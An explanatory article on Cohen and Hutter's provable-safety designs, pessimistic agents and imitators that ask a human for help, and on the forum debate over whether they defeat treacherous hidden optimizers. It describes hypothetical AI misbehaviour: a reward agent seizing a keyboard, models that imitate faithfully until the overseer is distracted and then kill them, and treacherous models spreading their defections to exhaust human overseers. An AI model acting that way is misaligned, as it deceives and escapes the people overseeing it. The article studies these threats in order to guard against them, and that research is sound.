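# Cohen and Hutter's formal guarantees for imitation learners that ask for help

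## How can a learner avoid a disaster its designers never described?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by watching a demonstrator, a person or policy that already acts well. The imitator tries to choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would in the same situation. Developers use this method when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to specify, as with driving a car or writing to customers. Usually the demonstrator first acts while the program records, and then the program acts alone.

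An imitator's output changes what it sees next, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. If an imitator driving a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it sees the road from a position that a careful demonstrator never reached, so it has no example of how to steer back and is more likely to err again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reports a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. An imitator that errs with probability ε per action in the demonstrator's situations can accumulate an error of up to T²ε over T actions of its own. With one error per thousand actions and a hundred actions per run, the bound is 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, the total would be 0.1.

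Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the world restarts after each run. As Cohen and colleagues put it, that suits a driver who gets a new car after every crash, but not one who has only one car. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal version of the problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell from what it knows which is which. Most learning algorithms have guarantees that depend on trying everything, but here a single try can lock in low reward forever.

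Asking a helper questions can keep a learner safe, but only with some assumption about what there is to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general a learner either queries its helper constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They found an exception when the helper's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless.

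### Two worries

A learner misgeneralizes when it fits its training data but extends them wrongly to new situations. If every cyclist in the training city wears a helmet, an imitator that has learned to yield to cyclists will behave there exactly like one that has learned to yield to helmets. The two will differ only when they meet a cyclist without a helmet or a helmet without a cyclist. For agents that seek reward, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this failure. In a new situation, the agent may plan with a wrong model of the world, or it may pursue a reward signal that no longer matches what its designers wanted.

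An imitator might also contain a hidden optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a process that has a goal and works out which outputs serve it. Training selects a model only for its predictions, and one way to predict a purposeful person is to contain such a process. Its goal may differ from the demonstrator's. If good behaviour serves that goal until some later moment, the process can behave perfectly until then, and no earlier data will expose it. A hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment and then predicts something harmful is called a treacherous model. Unlike the helmet imitator, whose errors depend on which situations happen to arise, a treacherous model could fail exactly where the damage is greatest.

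In both cases, hypotheses that give the same account of the past make different predictions about the future, so a learner that commits to one of them risks being wrong. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who have worked on this problem since 2020 with several coauthors, build learners that consider many hypotheses and let a human decide when the plausible ones conflict.

### Weighing hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's learners start from a model class, a countable set of hypotheses. "Countable" means that the hypotheses could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends, as the set of all computer programs could be. Each hypothesis gets a prior weight, which is the probability the learner assigns it before seeing any data, and the weights sum to one. A common choice favours short programs by halving the weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another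 starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

After each observation, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of its hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The results are called posterior weights. If one hypothesis gave the latest observation a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.2, the ratio of the first's weight to the second's quadruples. If both gave it the same probability, the ratio stays the same, and most of the safety proof below relies on this fact.

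Bayes' rule can only redistribute weight among the hypotheses in the learner's class, so the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true hypothesis. This is a weak assumption if the class contains all programs, but then nobody can carry out the computation. Such a class also contains every computable treacherous model, each with some positive weight. Under realizability, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. This is because the inverse of that weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying a stake by c is at most 1/c.

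### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) observe that designers could program an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they could define them, but in a complex world they cannot. They propose a reinforcement learner, an agent that receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to collect as much as it can. The agent can ask a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, to choose an action for it.

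Each of the agent's hypotheses is a world-model that takes the entire history so far and a proposed action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that situations ever recur or that mistakes can be undone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, and the discounted total is scaled so that the value of any plan also lies between 0 and 1.

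A number beta (β), between 0 and 1, sets the agent's caution. At each step the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds beta. That is its top set. For each policy it works out the expected discounted reward under every model in the top set and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's pessimistic value. It then picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest:

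policy = argmax over π of [ min over ν in the top set of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world-model ν, starting from the present history.

Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, and the rest share the remaining 0.02. An untried plan is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in the first two and 0.45 in the third. An agent that averaged over these models would value the untried plan at about 0.81 and the familiar one at about 0.49, so it would choose the untried plan. With beta at 0.95, the top set holds all three models, the untried plan has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent stays with the familiar plan. With beta at 0.85, the third model drops out of the set and the agent chooses the untried plan.

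Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post explaining the design, which shares the paper's title, offers a case closer to the real fear (michaelcohen 2020). An advanced agent running on a computer in Oxford might consider two accounts of its reward, one in which reward tracks how satisfied the operators are and another in which it tracks which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the agent gives enough weight to the keyboard account, it has reason to seize the keyboard. But if the operators' account is also in the top set, the pessimistic value of seizing the keyboard can be no higher than the value under that account, which is low because the operators would be dissatisfied. The paper presents this argument as informal, but it does show how the rule bears on misgeneralization, since the agent doesn't have to identify the right account of its reward as long as that account is in the top set.

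Pessimism alone would make the agent timid, because an untried action nearly always looks bad in some plausible model, so exploration has to come from the mentor. The agent keeps a second posterior, over models of the mentor's policy, and updates it on the steps where the mentor acted. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It also computes Y, the best pessimistic value available, and draws a positive random number Z. If X exceeds Y + Z, the agent queries the mentor, who chooses the action. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.8, and the familiar plan gives Y = 0.45, the agent queries with probability 0.175.

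The agent is also certain to ask for help if every available policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. They require the rewards that people actually give to stay above some fixed positive amount, so that the condition arises only finitely often.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Two results concern usefulness, and both assume that the true world and the true mentor are in their respective classes. With probability one, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of a query goes to zero. Both results rest on a lemma about the top set. As data accumulate, each world-model either comes to agree with the truth about the consequences of the agent's actions or loses all its weight, so eventually every model in the top set makes nearly correct predictions. If the mentor's policy were still worth more,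 the agent would keep querying, see where the mentor's actions led, and correct its low estimate of them.

The performance result doesn't rule out disaster, because it compares the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent has already reached. Plaut and colleagues class it with guarantees under which earlier errors don't count against the agent. An agent that ruined its prospects on the first day could still match what the mentor would achieve from there. Protection against such a disaster has to come from a separate theorem, which Cohen and Hutter call Probably Respecting Precedent.

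Take any event E, defined as a set of histories that each end in an action. E might be "the agent has just pressed the red button", or something nobody has thought of. Write w(μ) for the prior weight of the true world μ. Then, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never, in its whole lifetime, takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor took that first step. The constant c_E is positive and depends on the event.

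The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical to the true world except that once E has happened, reward is zero forever. Its program is the true world's program plus a check for E, so if the class is rich enough to allow that check, μ_E is in the class and has some prior weight. The constant c_E is the ratio of μ_E's prior weight to the true world's.

Until E occurs, the two worlds give identical probabilities to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule keeps the weight of μ_E at exactly c_E times the weight of the truth. Models outside the top set hold less than 1 − β of the posterior in total, so μ_E must be in the set whenever its weight is greater than 1 − β. While it is there, any action that would trigger E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any action with a positive value, and if there is none, the zero condition makes it defer to the mentor.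 The agent can trigger E itself only if the truth's weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below, and the fair-game bound shows that this has probability at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

The designers don't need to describe E if they have an upper limit on how hard it is to compute, because the class already contains a pessimistic copy of the world for every event under that limit. Cohen's example in the forum post is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

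### The price of assurance

Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and c_E is 10⁻³. For 99% assurance, (1 − β)/10⁻⁹ may not exceed 0.01, so 1 − β can be at most 10⁻¹¹. The agent therefore has to guard against models that together hold all but one part in a hundred billion of its posterior.

Those inputs are generous. Under a prior that halves with each bit, they correspond to a world whose program is about twenty bits long and a catastrophe that takes about ten more bits to detect. Each further bit in the description of the catastrophe halves the permitted value of 1 − β. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can lead for a number of steps first, and the resulting posterior can then serve as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large in practice. If w(μ) rose to one half, 1 − β could be 5 × 10⁻⁶. But this warm-up does not change c_E, because no data from before E can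 distinguish the true world from its pessimistic copy.

A top set that large can include some strange models of the world. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later essay by one of the 2020 paper's authors, pictures the worst-case rule as an adversary who invents plausible worlds in which the agent's plans end badly. If the adversary can do this for every action, the agent cannot act. The essay gives the example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, which the adversary should not be able to use. michaelcohen concedes that he does not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism anyone could trust. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work in a comment under the post, took the concern to be that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. The theorem on queries rules this out for any beta below one, but only in the limit, with no bound on how long that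 takes. It also does not show that queries ever stop, since their probability can shrink towards zero so slowly that they go on forever.

The agent is also intractable for any large model class, so a practical version would have to approximate its beliefs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that, in a related design, such approximation can change when an agent hands over control.

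The theorem requires that a program can recognize E within the time and memory limits that define the model class, and that the true world fits within the same limits. It also concerns only actions that complete E immediately, whereas most disasters worth fearing would happen long after the actions that cause them. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E next year" is also an event, but it may be much harder to compute than E and so fall outside the class.

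The mentor also has to be trustworthy, in the sense of never completing a dangerous sequence of actions, even without recognizing it as dangerous. If the mentor does trigger E and rewards keep arriving, the data rule out the copy of the world in which they stop, and the learner loses its protection against E. The proof does not depend on what E is, so the same barrier applies to good events that have never happened before.

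Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent improves on part of this. Its prior allows for rewards as low as a large negative number −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent defers to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T to the power 2/3. Their safety condition depends on the complexity of the event and no longer on the weight of the true world. The agent is still uncomputable, and its mentors must still be safe.

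Vanessa Kosoy studied a related approach, in which the learner delegates to an advisor any action it cannot yet show to be safe. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) derived an explicit bound on lost reward, assuming that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and that the advisor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally.

### A mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter say they wondered whether the pessimistic agent turns into a copy of its mentor as beta approaches one. One corollary gives some support to this idea. If a program can tell with little enough computation which actions the mentor would never take, then the probability that the agent never takes any of them goes to one as beta does.

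Cohen and Hutter's counterexample has two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. Neither action stays unprecedented for long, so the agent has no lasting reason for caution about heads, and it prefers heads for the higher reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any beta, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability one. An observer testing whether the coin is fair will eventually become 99% certain that it is not. If the mentor had made every choice, this would have happened only with a small probability.

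A simple program can recognize the observer's verdict, so the theorem on precedent applies to that event. With beta close enough to one, the agent will probably not be the one to push the count past the observer's threshold. But the count is certain to pass it, so the mentor must usually push it past, with an ordinary fair flip, after the agent has brought it very close. The exemption for the mentor's actions therefore covers even events that the agent has almost brought about.

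Cohen and Hutter see the agent's divergence from its mentor as partly good, since an agent that could never outperform its mentor would have little advantage over an imitator. The divergence is less welcome to people who want events to unfold as they would have with the human in charge, which ruling out unprecedented events does not ensure. They need a learner whose probability of taking each action stays close to the human's. The 2022 imitator aims for this by dropping the reward and applying the worst-case rule to the demonstrator's choices.

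## How does the imitator decide when to act and when to ask, and what is proved about it?

The T²ε bound on accumulated error applies to repeated episodes of T steps that each start afresh. Cohen and colleagues recount that Ross and Bagnell also found a better training method, which reduces the bound to Tε in environments where an imitator can nearly recover from a mistake. In the earlier example of a hundred actions with one error per thousand, this lowers the bound from 10 to 0.1.

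*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) removes the episode length from the bound for deterministic demonstrators, which always act the same way in the same situation. The imitator picks, from a finite class Π, the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. For half a million policies, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.004.

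Results like these require many independent episodes, but a driver with only one car has just one episode to learn from. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell built an imitator out of a general-purpose online learner, which keeps learning as it acts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this helps, because these learners are designed for tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, and the situations an imitator faces change as its policy changes.

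Cohen, Hutter and Nanda drop the division into episodes, so their imitator acts in a single history that never restarts, not even for training. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and respond to anything that has happened since the beginning. The imitator only has to predict what the demonstrator would do next, not learn how the environment works.

### From weights to actions

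Each hypothesis in the imitator's model class is a policy the demonstrator might be following. The imitator updates the posterior weights by Bayes' rule only on steps where the demonstrator chose the action, because the imitator's own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

At each step the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models ranked at or above it, where α is a caution parameter between 0 and 1. The top set can therefore never hold more than 1/α models. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

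P(imitator chooses a) = min over π in the top set of π(a)

These minimums add up to one if the models agree and to less than one if they don't. The remaining probability, θ, is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help, in which case the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose that there are two actions, A and B, that α is 0.2, and that the imitator has three models:

| Model | Weight | Weight needed | In top set? | Probability of A | Probability of B |
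|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M3 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The imitator plays A with probability 0.5, plays B with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.4. If it queries and the demonstrator picks B, the weights of M1, M2 and M3 become about 0.21, 0.52 and 0.28. M3 is then back in the top set, so a model that drops out can return. A smaller α, such as 0.1, would have kept M3 in the top set from the start. The imitator would then play A with probability 0.2, play B with probability 0.1, and query with probability 0.7.

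The imitator asks for help only when the models in its top set disagree. If they all give heads and tails equal probability, it flips the coin itself without asking. It can therefore copy the coin-flipping mentor, which the pessimistic agent of 2020 could not do.

### Why rare actions stay rare

Suppose M1 is the true demonstrator, who plays B with probability 0.1. The imitator plays B itself with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.4 it hands over to the demonstrator, who then plays B with probability 0.1. The total probability of B is therefore 0.14, which is 1.4 times the demonstrator's. An imitator that averaged M1 and M2 by weight would play B with probability 0.23.

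The factor of 1.4 is one case of a general limit, 1 + θ. While the true demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum probability for an action across that set can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for it, d. Queries add at most θ × d, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) × d. This limit approaches d as the imitator queries less, and it is zero for any action the demonstrator would never take.

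This argument needs the true demonstrator to stay in the top set, and Theorem 2 of the paper gives the probability of that. Write w for the true demonstrator's prior weight. Then

P(the true demonstrator is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The proof uses the same fair-game argument that protects the true world in the pessimistic agent. If w is one in a million, an α of 10⁻⁸ gives 99% assurance. Someone therefore has to estimate w before choosing α, but Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on how to do this.

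### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always queried would match its demonstrator perfectly and be useless. Theorem 1 limits the queries. With |A| for the number of available actions,

E[ sum over all steps of θ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The sum stays finite over an infinite lifetime, so θ has to shrink towards zero. But queries can still go on forever, as with the pessimistic agent. If θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 in the first million steps and keep growing. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/3), up to a constant.

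The cube on θ arises because the imitator observes the demonstrator only when it queries. Cohen and colleagues start with a simpler learner that observes every outcome, and show that a weighted average of its top models converges to the truth. Each top model has a weight of at least α in such an average, so it can't stay far from the truth without pulling the average away too. This gives a finite bound on the sum of θ², in which α⁻² comes from the size of the weights and another α⁻¹ from the number of top models. The imitator queries with probability θ, which adds one more factor of θ to each term.

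Theorem 3 bounds the imitator's error, measured at each step by adding up the gaps between its probability and the demonstrator's for every action. If the true demonstrator stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubed errors over the whole lifetime is at most s/(1 − α/w). The imitator's own choices therefore converge to the demonstrator's.

### From similar actions to similar events

Small errors at each step could still add up to a very different course of events. The last two theorems address this. They require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to who chose an action. The environment is unfair if, for example, a customer leaves on learning that a program wrote the reply. A demonstrator is unfair if they become more careful after noticing that the program has been driving. Without fairness, the aim would be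 impossible to achieve, because the same actions could have different consequences depending on who took them.

Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between the first t steps of the imitator's history and those of a history in which the demonstrator always acts. Here the KL divergence is the amount of evidence that an observer of the imitator's run should expect to gather that the demonstrator was not choosing every action. If the true demonstrator stays in the top set,

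KL ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

A run eight times as long can yield about four times as much evidence. The evidence per step goes to zero, but the theorem allows the total to grow without limit, so a patient observer might eventually tell the two apart. Cohen announced the paper in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. When a commenter asked how much data would bring the divergence below a given level, Cohen answered that no amount of data makes the bound approach zero.

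Theorem 5, Preserving Unlikeliness, is the paper's main result. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator stays in the top set. Then

q ≤ t²s / [ log(t²s / (27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3))) ]³.

Cohen and colleagues derive this from an inequality that is easier to read:

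q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

The exponential comes from multiplying the factors 1 + θ over all t steps. It contains q because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average. A rare event might happen only in histories where the imitator queries far more than usual, and the rarer the event, the more queries those histories can contain, which is why q falls so slowly as p falls. The bound on the event's total probability under the imitator also includes α/w, for the chance that the true demonstrator drops out of the top set.

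Earlier theory assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be, but Theorem 5 does not. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because people keep the worst events very unlikely, so a rise in the probability of such an event from 10⁻⁹ to 1% should worry them much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

### A travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices for each client, and picks "yes" for each choice with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible probabilities for each of the twelve choices, there are 3¹² (531,441) models. They set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps with each of 20 random seeds. The imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, about 1.5% of the steps, and lost no client.

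The small α made the imitator cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probabilities that models in the top set assigned to one combination of choices for the second client still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11.

The proved bounds are far weaker than the simulation results. With 17 available actions and a uniform prior over the models, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. θ is at most one, so the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 for any learner. Theorem 1 would begin to limit the number of queries only in runs of more than 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. It therefore doesn't explain the few hundred queries in the simulation, which are evidence of how the algorithm behaves in one small, tidy problem.

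Theorem 5 is just as loose. For a run of this length, its bound on q is below one only if p is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹), a decimal with some 27 billion billion zeros after the point, so it does not come close to ruling out the rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Each factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so q is at most 2^t × p, which is below one whenever p is less than about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴. The method would still give a loose bound if we knew the true number of queries, because if the query probabilities in a run add up to 487, the factors could multiply to as much as e⁴⁸⁷, or about 10²¹¹.

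This problem does not arise for two kinds of disaster. The first is an event that the demonstrator would never bring about. In that case p and q are both zero, and the only remaining risk is that the true demonstrator drops out of the top set, which has a probability of at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ in the travel agency example. The second is a single disastrous action that the demonstrator is very unlikely to take in any situation. If the demonstrator's probability of taking it is never above 10⁻⁹ per step, the imitator's is never above 2 × 10⁻⁹ while the true demonstrator is in the top set. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator's total probability of taking the action is then less than one in ten thousand.

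The guarantees still give almost no protection against a disaster that builds up over many steps, each a little more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. For example, a demonstrator driving a car might almost never drift towards the kerb, but might handle the car badly from there. An imitator that drifted there more often would copy the bad handling.

### A fourth power

The bounds are so large mainly because of the prior weight w. The formula for s contains both 1/w and α⁻³, and α has to be smaller than w for Theorem 2 to give any assurance, so s grows with the fourth power of 1/w. If the prior halves with each bit of program length, making the demonstrator's program one bit longer multiplies s by sixteen, and making it ten bits longer multiplies s by about a trillion. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues note that the errors of an ordinary Bayesian predictor grow only with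 the logarithm of 1/w, and those of a predictor that always uses only its single most probable model grow with 1/w.

Cohen and colleagues call the fourth power disappointing. As a partial remedy, they suggest pre-training, in which the demonstrator chooses the first actions, as in the pessimistic agent's warm-up. If, at each step, half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true demonstrator's weight roughly doubles each time, and twenty such steps multiply it by about a million. But if each wrong model errs at a single, different step, pre-training removes them one at a time and the true demonstrator's weight barely rises. Treacherous models could be spread out in this way, and how many queries they would force is disputed.

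Even successful pre-training leaves the bounds loose. Suppose pre-training raised w to one half in the travel agency, and the designers accepted 99% assurance instead of near-certainty. They could then set α to 0.005, and s would fall from 2 × 10⁵⁰ to about 8 × 10⁹. Theorem 1 would still not constrain a run of fewer than eight billion steps.

Cohen and colleagues found only a roundabout proof of their bound, and they say that stronger results may exist. In the discussion of the 2021 post, Cohen accepted an example in which the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to 1/w, so no proof can make the general dependence logarithmic. There is still a wide gap between that minimum and the fourth power in the current bound. Someone also asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small ε. Cohen thought so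 but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

Later work has used the theorems without strengthening them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reuse the top set and Theorems 1 and 2 unchanged in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They describe the imitator as intractable and how to approximate it as an open question. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for a learner with a mentor, the total loss from mistakes can shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. Their result assumes instead that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, and it limits lost performance rather than the distance from a demonstrator's behaviour. The discussion of the 2021 post also sketches a tighter limit on queries for deterministic demonstrators, which depends on the prior weight of treacherous models relative to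 the true one.

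## Do the proofs rule out harm from optimizers hidden inside an imitator?

Theorem 5's bound is the same whether a model's error comes from ignorance or from an optimizer trying to cause the bad event. On that basis, Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a theoretical solution to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that the model training selects has no conflicting goals of its own.

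Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that Bayes' rule selects the models here, and that it could select an optimizer that predicts well until it has a chance to do harm. Hubinger withdrew the objection, but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training departs from Bayes' rule. Shah also doubted that the result addresses what makes the problem hard in practice.

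### One honest model is enough

Suppose the imitator answers a company's email. In response to a certain complaint, the demonstrator would send a refund with probability 0.9, pass the complaint to a manager with probability 0.1, and never send the customer database. After months of perfect predictions, a treacherous model gives probability 1 to sending the database. If the true demonstrator is also in the top set, the lowest probability for each of the three actions is zero, so the imitator is certain to query. The demonstrator then either sends a refund or passes the complaint to a manager. The treacherous model gave both actions probability zero, so its weight falls to zero after causing only a query.

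A subtler model could achieve slightly more. Cohen describes one that only shifts probability between actions the demonstrator might really take, without trying to seize control. Suppose the demonstrator would choose each of two replies with probability 0.5, and the treacherous model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator then queries with probability 0.2, and the first reply goes out with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. This is the largest increase that the factor 1 + θ allows, and each such query reduces the treacherous model's weight on average.

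The protection disappears if the true demonstrator is not in the top set. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, constructed a case with 10¹⁰ policies of equal weight. Each wrong policy plans for a different goal and foresees that the demonstrator will smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves. So the wrong policies all imitate perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator.

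With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10⁴ of these tied policies. If the imitator breaks ties at random, the true policy has one chance in a million of being among them, so the imitator will almost certainly kill the demonstrator. Later queries then go unanswered, from which the imitator learns that the demonstrator's policy is to do nothing. Cohen had said that wrong models will lose their weight once they err, but in this case that happens only after the demonstrator is dead.

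With α below 10⁻¹⁰, all the policies stay in the top set and the true one blocks the killing. Holtman accepted that the method provably solves the problem in this range, at least on some definitions. The example doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which gives no guarantee when α is larger than the true demonstrator's prior weight.

### What the queries cost

Holtman's wrong policies all err at the same moment, so a single query eliminates them all. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case that requires many more queries. Suppose there are N equally weighted models of a deterministic demonstrator, only one of them right, and N decisions to make. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a different wrong model errs and the rest predict correctly. At every decision, therefore,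 one model disagrees with all the others, and on one occasion that model is right. The imitator has to query every time, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true demonstrator's prior weight. Christiano put w for a real person at probably less than 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it a preposterous picture of the real world, at least at the start. If the first thing the demonstrator writes is a particular paragraph, at least half of the models that began with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. While the models keep halving like this, the number of halvings needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For Christiano's figure, that is still about 10¹⁴, although one long answer could produce many halvings at once.

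Eventually, the remaining rival models may all be able to predict the demonstrator perfectly but err on purpose. Cohen argued that the number of further queries then depends on the ratio of treacherous to honest weight, which could be far smaller than 1/w. Christiano replied that this ratio could be enormous too. If models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest one needed a hundred more bits than an effective treacherous one. Under a prior that halves with each bit, that difference gives a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Answering that many queries at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

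The number of queries doesn't depend on the ratio alone, because one query can stop a single treacherous model however much weight it has. The learner needs many queries only if there are many such models and they err at different times. Christiano pointed out that a hundred spare bits leave room for about 2¹⁰⁰ variants, all simpler than the honest model. Variants that differ only in padding would err at the same time, but the spare bits could also specify different times to err.

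Cohen expected many treacherous models to choose the same few important moments rather than spread out their errors in this way. Spreading out would help the models as a group, by exhausting the people who answer queries, but no single model gains from sacrificing itself early. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when a query is nearly certain. If people will answer only a billion queries and there are two billion competent treacherous models, some of the two billion best opportunities must carry at most a 50% chance of a query.

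Cohen replied that the imitator has no such budget. The models make their predictions first, and any disagreement in the top set can trigger a query. A clever treacherous model would realize this and could only hope that the operators raise α after a very large number of queries. Hubinger suggested that treacherous models might cooperate, and another commenter, Ofer, suggested that some might prefer a rival's takeover to having the experiment shut down. Cohen thought few would, since a world run by a random rival would probably contain little that they value. Cohen is right that the algorithm as defined never runs out of queries, but Christiano's argument applies once people are no longer willing to answer them.

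Vanessa Kosoy offered a way to express the cost exactly. In Kosoy's sketch, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, the learner discards any hypothesis with less, and the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. The learner knows both δ and ε. At each step it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, does the same for 1, and compares the totals:

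- If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total.
- Otherwise it queries.

A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses could not have produced it alone, so the benign ones must favour the same action. When the totals are closer than that, the answer to a query eliminates about half of the surviving weight, as long as that weight is much larger than ε. This phase takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, only about ε of weight is left, and each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so there can be at most about ε/δ further queries. The total is roughly

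log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 10⁻⁹, that comes to about 20 + 1,000 queries, compared with a billion if the number were 1/δ. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for deterministic humans. When people sometimes act at random, a treacherous model can shift probabilities slightly, which is harder to detect. Christiano expected the number of queries to depend on the square of ε/δ in that case, which would be a million in this example. Christiano still thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

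The sketch also assumes that any mixture of benign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy had earlier called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Cohen's minimum rule doesn't need this assumption, because it compares every action with the probability that the true demonstrator would take it.

Abram Demski reviewed this family of methods in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), calling the shared idea the consensus algorithm. Cohen had argued that realizability is easier to meet for imitation because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that an exact copy of a brain would be one hypothesis among a vast number. Even for a brain of 100 neurons with ten possible states each, the algorithm would have to run 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Cohen's theorems carry the same computational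 burden, since α has to be smaller than w and the top set can hold up to 1/α models.

Demski also observed that no computable formula can limit how long the last wrong model can last before its predictions go wrong. A short program can predict correctly until some enormous calculation finishes and then change its predictions. Because a query can come at any time, developers can't keep the imitator somewhere safe until it has finished learning and then release it without supervision.

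### Harm without a harmful action

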